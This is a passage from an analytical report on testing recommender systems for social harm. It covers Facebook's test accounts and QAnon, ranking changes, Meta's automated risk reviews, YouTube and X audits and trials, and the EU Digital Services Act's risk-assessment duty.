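Facebook had run a similar test in India a few months earlier. On February 4, 2019, a researcher opened an account as a person living in the southern state of Kerala and kept it running for three weeks. The account followed a simpler rule than Carol's, accepting every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page. According to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, the account was flooded with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. The researcher remarked on the number of images of dead people in the feed. MPR News (2021) quotes the researcher as "shocked" and gives the title of the internal note as "An Indian Test User's Descent into a Sea of Polarizing, Nationalistic Messages".

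Haugen remembered the test differently. She told the House January 6th Committee that the account had expressed interest in topics connected with the BJP, India's Hindu nationalist governing party. If the account began with nationalist interests, Facebook intensified an existing preference, but if it only accepted recommendations, as both news reports state, Facebook's software also introduced the nationalist content.

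During the three weeks, a militant attack in disputed Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. Any Indian feed would probably have become more violent and nationalistic that month. To separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the news, the researcher would have needed a second account, open over the same weeks, that accepted no recommendations and followed a few ordinary pages.

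Haugen described two more tests. The researcher behind Carol also created an account with centre-left interests, which Haugen remembered as "Karen", to see how long it took to reach radical content. A different team used the method to investigate rumours that Facebook was showing anorexia-related posts to people who had expressed an interest in healthy eating. According to Haugen, all these tests showed the same drift towards extremes. Carol's result is therefore less likely to have been a fluke or peculiar to conservative politics.

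### What a single account can prove

A test account can prove that a path exists. Carol's went from Fox News to QAnon in under a week, and no figure about the average user could refute that. But one account gives almost no information about how many people take the path. Even if the researcher had drawn Carol at random from all new conservative users, her reaching QAnon in a single attempt would rule out only rates below 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* describes the study as using several accounts, but a handful would not narrow the range much.

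Carol was also unlike most real users. She had no friends whose posts might have diluted her feed, and she accepted far more suggestions than most people do. Both differences probably brought her to conspiracy content faster than usual. Her refusal to join the QAnon group may have had the opposite effect, since a real user drawn to conspiracy theories would have joined.

Facebook used this weakness in its defence. It told NBC News that Carol was "a study of a hypothetical user", according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). The description was accurate, but Facebook had the data to find out what happened to real users, and some of its other research counted them. NBC News' *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show* describes an internal investigation that found thousands of QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers. This showed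 that the problem was large, but not how members had found the groups. Haugen recalled an internal finding from 2016 that around 65 percent of people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany did so because Facebook had recommended them. That figure covers only people who joined, so it does not show what share of all users received such a recommendation and ignored it.

Outsiders came closer to measuring this by studying real users. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, recorded the groups that Facebook recommended to a panel of more than 1,900 US users. In December 2020, it found 12 political groups among the 100 that Facebook recommended most often. Almost a quarter of the top 100 groups for Trump voters were political, and Facebook suggested one Tucker Carlson fan group to about one in five Trump voters on the panel. The top 100 for people who had not voted contained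 no political groups.

A panel can therefore estimate how common a recommendation is, which Carol's creator could not do, but it is worse at identifying the cause. A Trump voter might be recommended a political group because of years of clicking, because friends belong to it or because the software favours such groups, and the panel does not separate these causes. The test account removes the effects of friends and past clicks. Later researchers combined some advantages of both methods by running many automated accounts.

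Low rates can also mislead, because a very small share of recommendations could still reach a large share of users. When The Markup reported more political recommendations in June 2021, Facebook replied that the groups in question made up at most 0.2 percent of all the group recommendations The Markup's panel had received. At that rate, a user who saw 500 group suggestions over several months would see an average of one political group.

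### What Facebook changed

Carol's creator proposed that Facebook remove content containing known conspiracy references, stop awarding "top contributor" badges to people who posted misinformation in comments, and lower the number of followers at which it verified page administrators' identities. Almost all the colleagues who read the study were supportive. One praised it and asked whether the researcher knew of "any concrete changes that came out of this".

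No answer to that question has become public. Facebook told reporters in 2021 that the study was one of many examples of its commitment to studying and improving its platform, and pointed out that it had since stopped recommending political groups. The company eventually announced a platform-wide ban on QAnon in October 2020, as the Daily Dot notes, and later reported taking down tens of thousands of QAnon pages, groups and accounts (CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*).

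The ban came 15 months after the Carol study. An employee who resigned in 2020 complained about the delay in a farewell letter, which CBS News dates to August of that year. The employee wrote that Facebook had known for over a year that its recommendations could quickly lead people to conspiracy groups, but had hesitated to ban or filter groups like QAnon "until just last week", by which time the theory had supporters running for Congress. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette attributes this statement to the researcher who had created Carol. The employee also claimed that decision-makers had stifled well-supported fixes, often because they feared how the public and politicians would react.

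Employees who reviewed the company's record in March 2021 reached a similar conclusion. They described what they called "the pattern", in which Facebook took little or no action against QAnon and the movements that denied the 2020 election result until they had gained a following, and then removed their content. This only weakly supports the idea that the test accounts guided policy. The research may well have contributed to the eventual ban, but if Facebook had treated it as an early warning, it would have acted before QAnon had millions of followers.

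Facebook also reversed at least one effective safeguard. QAnon groups grew partly through mass invitations, and Vice quotes an internal report in which one member sent more than 377,000 in under five months, or at least 2,500 a day. Haugen said that for 30 days Facebook would show people content from a group that had invited them, even if they hadn't accepted, and would count any reaction to that content as a decision to follow the group. Before the 2020 election the company limited each user to 100 invitations a day. Facebook then lifted the limit and, according to the report, did so because of a "significant regression on Group growth".

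The halt on recommending political groups lasted longer but worked badly. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in October 2020 that the recommendations had stopped, but The Markup's panel was still receiving them in December and January. Facebook began an internal investigation on the day The Markup published its findings. Engineers found that servers and phones stored lists of recommended groups and sometimes updated them only every 24 to 48 hours, so users kept seeing groups that Facebook had already classified as political. The classification also considered only the previous seven days of posts, so a political group became eligible for recommendation again after a week without discussing politics. Six months later, The Markup's panel was still receiving some political groups. Companies therefore also need to test whether a harmful recommendation has stopped after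 they decide to stop it. In this case, an outside newsroom was the first to report that it hadn't.

### The 2018 ranking change

Facebook's employees also studied the software that ranks posts in the main feed. In 2018 the company changed the ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It wanted people to interact with posts instead of passively clicking, and said the change would show them more from friends and family.

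In outline, a ranking of this kind predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or reshare each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Friendly and furious comments get the same weight. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A family photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A provocative political post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it appears higher in the feed.

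Some outsiders saw the danger at the time. Frederic Filloux, a media commentator, warned in 2018 that giving more weight to groups would leave users in silos full of fake news and extremism. Around the same time, the researcher Renée DiResta called Facebook's group recommendations "a conspiracy correlation index". An ethics red team ought to raise concerns like these before a launch, and could do so without access to Facebook's data.

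Facebook's own research later found that its ranking changes had "unhealthy" side effects. According to CBS News, models meant to increase interaction between friends and family were driving users towards misinformation and divisive content. Facebook replied that the changes were not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook is to blame for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the new ranking gave some harmful posts more reach.

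*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) proposes how this could affect people with moderate views. When a ranking system favours highly engaging posts, what extreme users consume becomes more visible to everyone else. Less extreme users then tend to consume it too, which further supports its high ranking. The model is general, so it shows how such a loop could work but not how strong it was on Facebook.

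Facebook had better tools than test accounts for measuring the effect. It could run A/B tests, and it seems to have kept a "holdout", a group of users left on an older version for comparison with everyone else. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists an internal document called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". Academics working with Meta made the same kind of comparison in experiments during the 2020 election.

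Facebook's response to the proposed fixes was mixed. In April 2020 a researcher reported that Zuckerberg did not want to proceed with parts of a plan to reduce bad content in the feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement. Boland called this a perfect example of growth and safety being at odds. But Facebook did make some changes. The published documents include launch notices for replacing "downstream impact" in the ranking of civic and health content. This measure predicted the further interactions a post would generate as people reshared it. Another notice covers a way to reduce the influence of angry reactions. Facebook was evidently willing to make engagement less of a goal for certain subjects, but Zuckerberg resisted a broader change that would reduce engagement overall.

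This had happened before. Input's *Facebook knew it was divisive and resisted reform anyway* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into proposals that dated back to 2016. Executives let many of them lapse, worried about appearing biased against conservatives and about side effects on harmless organisations such as the Girl Scouts. The second worry is partly reasonable, because a rule restricting unusually active groups will catch some enthusiastic volunteers along with the extremists, but a company could test for that and adjust the rule before abandoning it.

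Around the 2020 election, Facebook relied instead on temporary "break the glass" measures, such as slowing the creation of new groups. Haugen compared them to a car's brake, which slows the car without changing its direction. An internal spreadsheet listed as many as 22 measures that the company rolled back after the vote. Facebook responded that it had adjusted the measures as conditions changed and had kept some in place well into February 2021.

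### How the launch review worked

Test accounts reveal problems in a product that people already use, whereas a launch review is supposed to catch them before release.

Haugen described one such review to the House January 6th Committee. Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which worked on risks to elections and public debate, held a Civic Integrity Launch Review for about two hours every Thursday. It also considered partly finished projects. At one meeting Haugen attended, the participants discussed the delay between a group's creation and when Facebook could judge whether it was safe. Until shortly before the 2020 election, people whose group Facebook had removed for violence could start another with the same name and administrators, and the new group began with a clean record. The participants decided against strong action because it would have slightly slowed the growth of new groups. Haugen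 heard later that Facebook had done something about the problem, but she didn't know what.

Meta also ran a more general system of privacy and integrity reviews, described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. The reviews covered new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and updates such as changes to ranking algorithms, safety features and the rules for sharing content. Reviewers, nearly all of them human, asked whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or worsen the spread of misleading or toxic content. They debated what unforeseen effects it might have and how people might misuse it. The product team could not release the change to Meta's billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

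Meta has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, since 2012. Current and former employees told NPR that the agreement made privacy reviews compulsory. They did not describe a similar US requirement for misinformation or other social harms, so Meta could relax that part of the review more freely.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

In 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an immediate AI-driven decision that identifies risks and lists requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself must verify that it has met those requirements. Human reviewers no longer examine projects by default, but they do so if a project involves new risks or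 the team asks for more feedback. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". A current employee said the rollout had been speeding up through April and May.

NPR reported that the teams building a product would now decide whether it needed a manual review. Privacy teams might also lose their authority over decisions to delay launches, according to eMarketer's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, which cites the technology publication The Information.

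Several current and former employees objected. A former executive told NPR that if the process meant faster launches with less scrutiny, Meta was "creating higher risks". Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. In the past, he said, some self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need to use more AI, with people checking it.

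Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents are hard to reconcile with the "low-risk" description, since they show Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Some decisions in those areas are surely minor, such as a change to the wording of a warning, but the people who want to launch do much of the judging of which ones are minor when they fill out the questionnaire.

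Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had looked at the decisions they made repeatedly, written rules in advance for the parts they could, and had software apply those rules. His example was a set of rules for deleting data. Anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a human. Sherman did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether software that applies human-written rules is making the decision.

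His example, a rule that a product must delete certain data within a set period, suits automation because the rule is clear and software may well apply it more reliably than a tired reviewer. The harm in Carol's feed is much harder to specify in advance because it arose over several days from the combination of her interests, the group recommendations, the ranking and the administrators who were exploiting them. An engineer proposing to give group recommendations a little more weight could answer every question honestly without realising that the change might send more people towards QAnon. Meta has promised to send new risks to human reviewers, but this only works if someone recognises that a risk is new.

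*Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues more broadly that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product, in what setting and with what effect on others. This claim is stronger than it needs to be, and may not hold as models improve. A capable model with access to Meta's internal research might well have connected a change in group recommendations with the Carol study. It is more doubtful that it could have done so from a form filled in by the product team.

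Human review did not guarantee safety either. People at Facebook knew about the risk when they declined, at the Thursday meeting, to act on dangerous new groups, and again when they lifted the limit on invitations. Both times they gave priority to growth. An automated system with strict rules could in principle be harder to persuade than a committee. But automating the reviews removes the chance for people debating a proposal to think of a harm that nobody has listed, and to hold the release while they look into it.

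Meta said in an internal announcement that decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. NPR took this to mean that European users might be partly insulated from the changes, and linked it to EU rules such as the Digital Services Act.

### The automated review in 2026

On March 31, 2026, Meta announced in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that it was turning its privacy review into a broader Risk Review programme "with AI at its core". By its own account, the programme identified risks earlier, applied safeguards more consistently, monitored products continuously and produced "dramatically better outcomes". According to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, the software fills in documents in advance, points out legal requirements and flags possible risks before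 a product reaches testing, while human experts remain central to the review.

Earlier warnings would be an improvement, and would partly address the complaint of Majumdar and colleagues that companies begin testing after making the important choices. But Meta's claim about outcomes needs evidence beyond faster paperwork and more consistent safeguards, which only measure the process. The company could count how many serious problems emerged after launch under each review system, or give human reviewers a random sample of the projects that the software had approved and publish how often they disagreed. Meta said in 2025 that it was auditing automated decisions, so it may already have figures on disagreement. No outsider appears to have published an assessment of how well the new review works.

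Meta has also been automating its review of what users post, which is separate from launch review. In June 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90 percent of content review for certain formats by the end of the year. Far fewer human reviewers would then be reading posts after a launch, and these reviewers are among the people most likely to notice when a new feature has begun to spread harmful posts.

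## Looking for filter bubbles on YouTube and X: automated accounts and trials with real users

Carol's journey to QAnon did not show how often Facebook's recommendations led users to such material, or what a woman like Carol would have found without them. Academic researchers have since studied both questions, mainly on YouTube and X, using thousands of automated accounts and trials with real users. Most of their results are less alarming than Carol's story, but the results also conflict, partly because researchers compare the recommendations with different baselines.

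### Training an account and following its recommendations

To audit a recommender system, a researcher gives an automated account a history, for instance by having it watch 100 videos with one political slant. The account then follows recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top one, and records every video the system offers. Afterwards the researcher labels these videos and compares them with a baseline.

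Recommendations depend on an account's watch history. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, point out that two early audits used accounts that had watched nothing, and so measured what YouTube recommends to new users. About 5 percent of the recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels in one audit, and 16 percent did in the other. Like The Markup's Facebook panel, studies of real viewers cannot easily separate the system's influence from the viewers' own choices. A trained account has a history but makes no choices of its own, so any change in what it receives comes from the system.

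The fixed rule makes the test easier to repeat than Carol's, because anyone can program another account to play the top video 20 times in a row. But hardly anyone watches YouTube that way.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

An amplification ratio compares how common a type of content is in what the system shows with how common it is in the baseline:

amplification ratio = share in the recommendations ÷ share in the baseline

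In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each of X's two feeds, one ranked by software and one chronological. Dividing a category's share of the ranked feed by its share of the chronological feed shows whether the ranking amplifies it (a ratio above 1) or reduces it (a ratio below 1). Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, a ratio of 1.17. For liberal posts the ratio was 1.03. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3 percent of the ranked feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one, a ratio of 0.42.

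The choice of baseline can reverse a test's conclusion. Suppose that 40 of every 100 videos a man chooses are far-right. An account with the same history that only follows recommendations gets 30, and a new account with no history gets 5. The account following recommendations gets six times as many far-right videos as the new account, so the system amplifies them strongly in response to the man's interest. But it gets only 0.75 times as many as he chooses for himself, so the recommendations reduce far-right videos relative to his own choices.

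Ratios also don't show absolute size. A rise from one video in 10,000 to three in 10,000 triples the share, but most viewers would never notice it. A launch review therefore needs the shares as well as the ratio.

### A hundred thousand accounts on YouTube

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* was published in its final version in December 2023 as *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The researchers trained 100,000 accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos chosen at random from its group. They then recorded each account's YouTube homepage and had the account follow the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 videos.

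The accounts encountered about 400,000 different videos, far too many for people to label. The researchers instead estimated each video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter, by counting how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 30 of the right-wing accounts and 10 of the left-wing ones, its slant would be (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. The method labels individual videos, which helps because a channel like CNN posts videos of varying slant. But it assumes that people mostly share what they agree with, so a video shared in mockery would get the wrong label.

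Haroon and colleagues found a clear but incomplete filter bubble on the homepage. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of the very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58 percent of the very-left accounts. About 16 percent of the very-left accounts got a top recommendation from the right, while 8 percent of the very-right accounts got one from the left.

The evidence for a rabbit hole was weaker. As the very-right accounts followed the trail of recommendations, the share of very-right videos rose by 37 percent, but the very-left accounts saw no similar rise. The videos hardly became more extreme. Over 20 steps, the average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 among very-right videos and from −0.75 to −0.79 among very-left ones.

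The 2022 draft reported slightly larger shifts, such as from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right, and concluded that YouTube led users to "increasingly radical content". The published version describes the shifts as statistically significant but too small to matter much. This reading is fairer, since even the draft's shifts were tiny on a scale two points wide. With so many accounts, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so a company running such an audit should decide beforehand how large a shift would delay a launch.

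Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against existing lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, yet 36 percent of the accounts encountered at least one. These figures are consistent, because if 2 percent of recommendations came from such channels, 20 independent recommendations would include at least one about a third of the time. The lists covered QAnon and white-identity channels but also categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so some of these encounters were with ordinary political opinion.

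The audit suggested that YouTube leaned to the right, since even accounts trained on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) describes another audit from the same year, which found that YouTube drew accounts away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. The findings may be compatible, because an account can get many right-wing recommendations and still lose them quickly once it stops choosing such videos. Neither audit supports a simple claim about which side YouTube favours.

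### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Even a perfect record of recommendations would not show what they caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Simply counting clicks would attribute the visit to the hat's page to the recommendation, but someone buying gloves may well have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, a viewer who clicks on a recommended far-right video after watching ten others may well have found it without the recommendation.

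*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit designed to address this problem. The researchers took real viewing histories from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices: one played the top video in the sidebar each time, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

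If recommendations push people towards extremes, the three rule-following accounts should watch more partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The researchers ran the experiment on 125 histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare in the panel. On average, the videos the rule-following accounts watched were less partisan. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material the person watched.

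Another experiment tested how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. When accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, while Haroon and colleagues find the growth in problematic recommendations disturbing. Much of this disagreement comes from their different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared partisan accounts with centrist ones, and the end of a trail with its beginning, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what a real viewer chose next. A system can offer a partisan far more partisan videos than it offers other people but still fewer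 than the partisan would choose, as in the example of the man who picks 40 far-right videos in 100.

The accounts also differed. Haroon's accounts had watched only videos of one slant, while most real partisans watch a wider mix. Hosseinmardi's accounts copied real people and were logged in, but the researchers scored whole channels instead of single videos.

The comparison with real viewers is a better way to judge whether YouTube pushes its current users towards extremes. But the people in the panel may have used YouTube for years, so earlier recommendations could have helped to form their tastes, and some of the videos they "chose" were probably recommended to them. The experiment measures what recommendations add over the next 60 videos for someone who already has a habit, but it cannot show how the habit began.

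Neither audit can settle whether YouTube radicalised people in the past, because the company changed its recommendations in 2019 and outsiders cannot recreate the older system to check. YouTube claimed the change cut the viewing time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent.

### What slanted recommendations do to opinions

Tests with automated accounts can't measure how recommendations change people's opinions. To study this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*).

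In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned about a week later to watch videos on that subject. After each video they chose the next from four recommendations, which the researchers had collected from the real YouTube and rearranged. Some participants got a balanced set, with two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other. The rest got a slanted set, with three on the same side and one on the other. After watching up to five videos, they answered the questions again.

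The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who saw balanced recommendations, liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. The researchers found effects on opinion only in the third experiment, where opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so small samples do not explain the general lack of effects. Unpersuasive videos do not explain it either, because moderates' opinions did respond to which side the first video took.

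The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect by giving people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues again found little effect on opinions.

This is good evidence against the idea that an evening of slanted recommendations radicalises the average viewer. But the average session lasted only 23 minutes, and the researchers accept that the effect could differ over months of exposure or among a small group of susceptible people. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines for ethical reasons. Most adults already have a view on gun control, so the result may not hold for a topic like QAnon, which someone like Carol may never have heard of.

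### Switching a feed off

Academics working with Meta studied real feeds for longer. During the 2020 US election, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

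The experiments ran around the election, when Facebook had introduced temporary "break the glass" measures that changed the ranked feed used as the comparison. In a 2024 response in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that the measures had reduced the misinformation in that feed, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking keeps misinformation down. Their objection is mainly about what people saw, but it also weakens the result on attitudes, because switching off an unusually mild ranking might well have less effect than switching off the normal one. The result still holds for the feed Facebook was running that autumn.

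Gauthier and colleagues raise a different doubt about timing, because the users had already spent years with the ranked feed. If the feed had led them to follow certain accounts, they would keep seeing those accounts after the ranking stopped.

### Switching a feed on

X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could test this. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, assigned at random. Roughly a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

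As on Facebook, switching off the ranked feed had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on moved people towards conservative positions. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 percent of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. The switched group was also more likely to follow conservative accounts (12 percent compared with 8 percent). In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could reconstruct, these new follows meant that people would see about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts even if they went back to the chronological feed.

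The lack of an effect from switching the ranked feed off is not due to a small sample, because that comparison had about three times as many people as the one for switching it on. It is harder to rule out that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differ from other users and react differently to a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

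Although the ranked feed did not make users more hostile to the other party, a trial that targeted hostile posts directly did find such an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week before the 2024 election. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another.

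Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the trial ended, so the trial doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

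Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Facebook's executives were reluctant to trade engagement for a less harmful feed, and this result suggests the loss may be smaller than they feared. But a trial of this size could miss a drop of one or two percent, which a company that sells advertising would notice.

### Twitter's held-back group

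Twitter could make a much larger comparison because it kept a randomly chosen group, with nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed while most other users had a ranked one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study that members of Twitter's ethics team worked on, used this group as the baseline for measuring how much the ranking extended politicians' reach. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

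Because Twitter assigned the groups at random, the ranking must have caused the difference in reach, but the comparison does not show why. The ranking might have favoured something about right-wing politicians' posts, such as their tone or the number of replies, without taking politics into account. Huszár and colleagues also measured only what the system distributed and not what readers thought of it.

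The ranking still affects a held-back group, because people on the chronological feed read posts by authors who have learned to write for it. If the ranking rewards outrage and authors produce more of it, outrage will increase in both feeds, and the comparison will miss that part of the harm.

### Testing before people use the product

Nearly all of this evidence comes from products already in public use. Before a launch, the feedback loop between users and ranking hardly exists, because nobody has yet clicked on anything or followed anyone. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, lists working out what recommenders cause as one of the field's open problems. A company can test a new ranking before launch in several ways, but none reproduces the whole loop.

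The easiest test is to run the new ranking on old data. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combines about 23 million film ratings with viewers' warnings about content such as gore or drug use. For each user, it divides the share of top recommendations that carry a given warning by the share of films in the user's history that carry it. A company could calculate the same ratio for a new ranking in an afternoon, without exposing anyone to that ranking. This would catch a system that immediately over-recommends violent films to people who seldom watch them, but not one that changes people's tastes over several months, because the histories stay the same whatever the system recommends.

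A replica like the one Liu and colleagues built lets a company observe the choices of real people. The company could show volunteers the planned recommendations and exaggerate their slant, as the researchers did, to see whether a stronger version does harm. Volunteers can give informed consent, and the test exposes few people. But half an hour on an imitation website cannot reproduce the effects of following new accounts for weeks.

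A company has to release the product to some real users to observe the whole loop. A staged release starts with a small random share of users and expands only if the results are acceptable. The X trial suggests that a comparison group is needed from the first day. If Meta or X launches a ranking to everyone and later switches it off for a test group, it may find no effect because the lasting changes have already happened.

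The groups also have to be large if the harm is rare. Suppose 1 percent of users end up with a feed dominated by conspiracy theories under the old ranking and 1.2 percent under the new one. The company would need about 43,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large platform can easily find that many, but the academic trials on X could not have detected such a change. The users in the first stage still bear the risk, and most of them won't know they are part of a test, so the company should decide in advance what result would make it stop.

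Simulated users would avoid that risk. The automated accounts in the YouTube audits were simple simulations that followed a rule or replayed a watch history regardless of what YouTube recommended. A language model can instead play a person with a given age, background and politics, read each recommendation and decide whether to click. Thousands of these simulated people could use a new feed for the equivalent of several months before its launch, and their clicks would feed back into the ranking.

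It is hard to know whether these automated accounts behave like people. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions on their behalf. The model matched their answers 85 percent as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive for surveys, but what people say in an interview may be a poor guide to what they click on. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed social simulations with language models in 2025 and found that many researchers had checked only whether the behaviour looked believable.

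The trials with real people offer a stricter check on a simulation. Liu's participants chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random. Simulated partisans who nearly always choose their own side would create a filter bubble that real viewers might not. A good simulation should also reproduce the result from X, where switching the ranking on changed whom people followed but switching it off did not. Language models' training data may include these published experiments, so a company would do better to test its simulation on unpublished results, such as those of its own past A/B tests.

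## TikTok in the European Union: a legal duty to assess risks before launch

European Union law requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of social harm from their services every year, and again before they release anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Much of what is known about how this duty works in practice comes from cases involving TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU in 2024 after launching it without submitting a risk assessment. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, accused TikTok of failing to assess properly how its main feed leads users into rabbit holes.

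### What the law requires

TikTok's duty to assess risks before launch comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as set out in the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). TikTok far exceeds that threshold, with about 170 million EU users according to McNeil's *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (2026).

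Article 34 requires a company to identify and analyse the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether its recommender system contributes to it. The company must also keep the assessment's supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request, as PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains.

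The article mentions design as well as misuse, so it covers the ordinary-use harms that ethics red teams look for. It doesn't prescribe a method, so a company could use a red team, test accounts, an A/B test or a meeting to review a spreadsheet, as long as the assessment is diligent.

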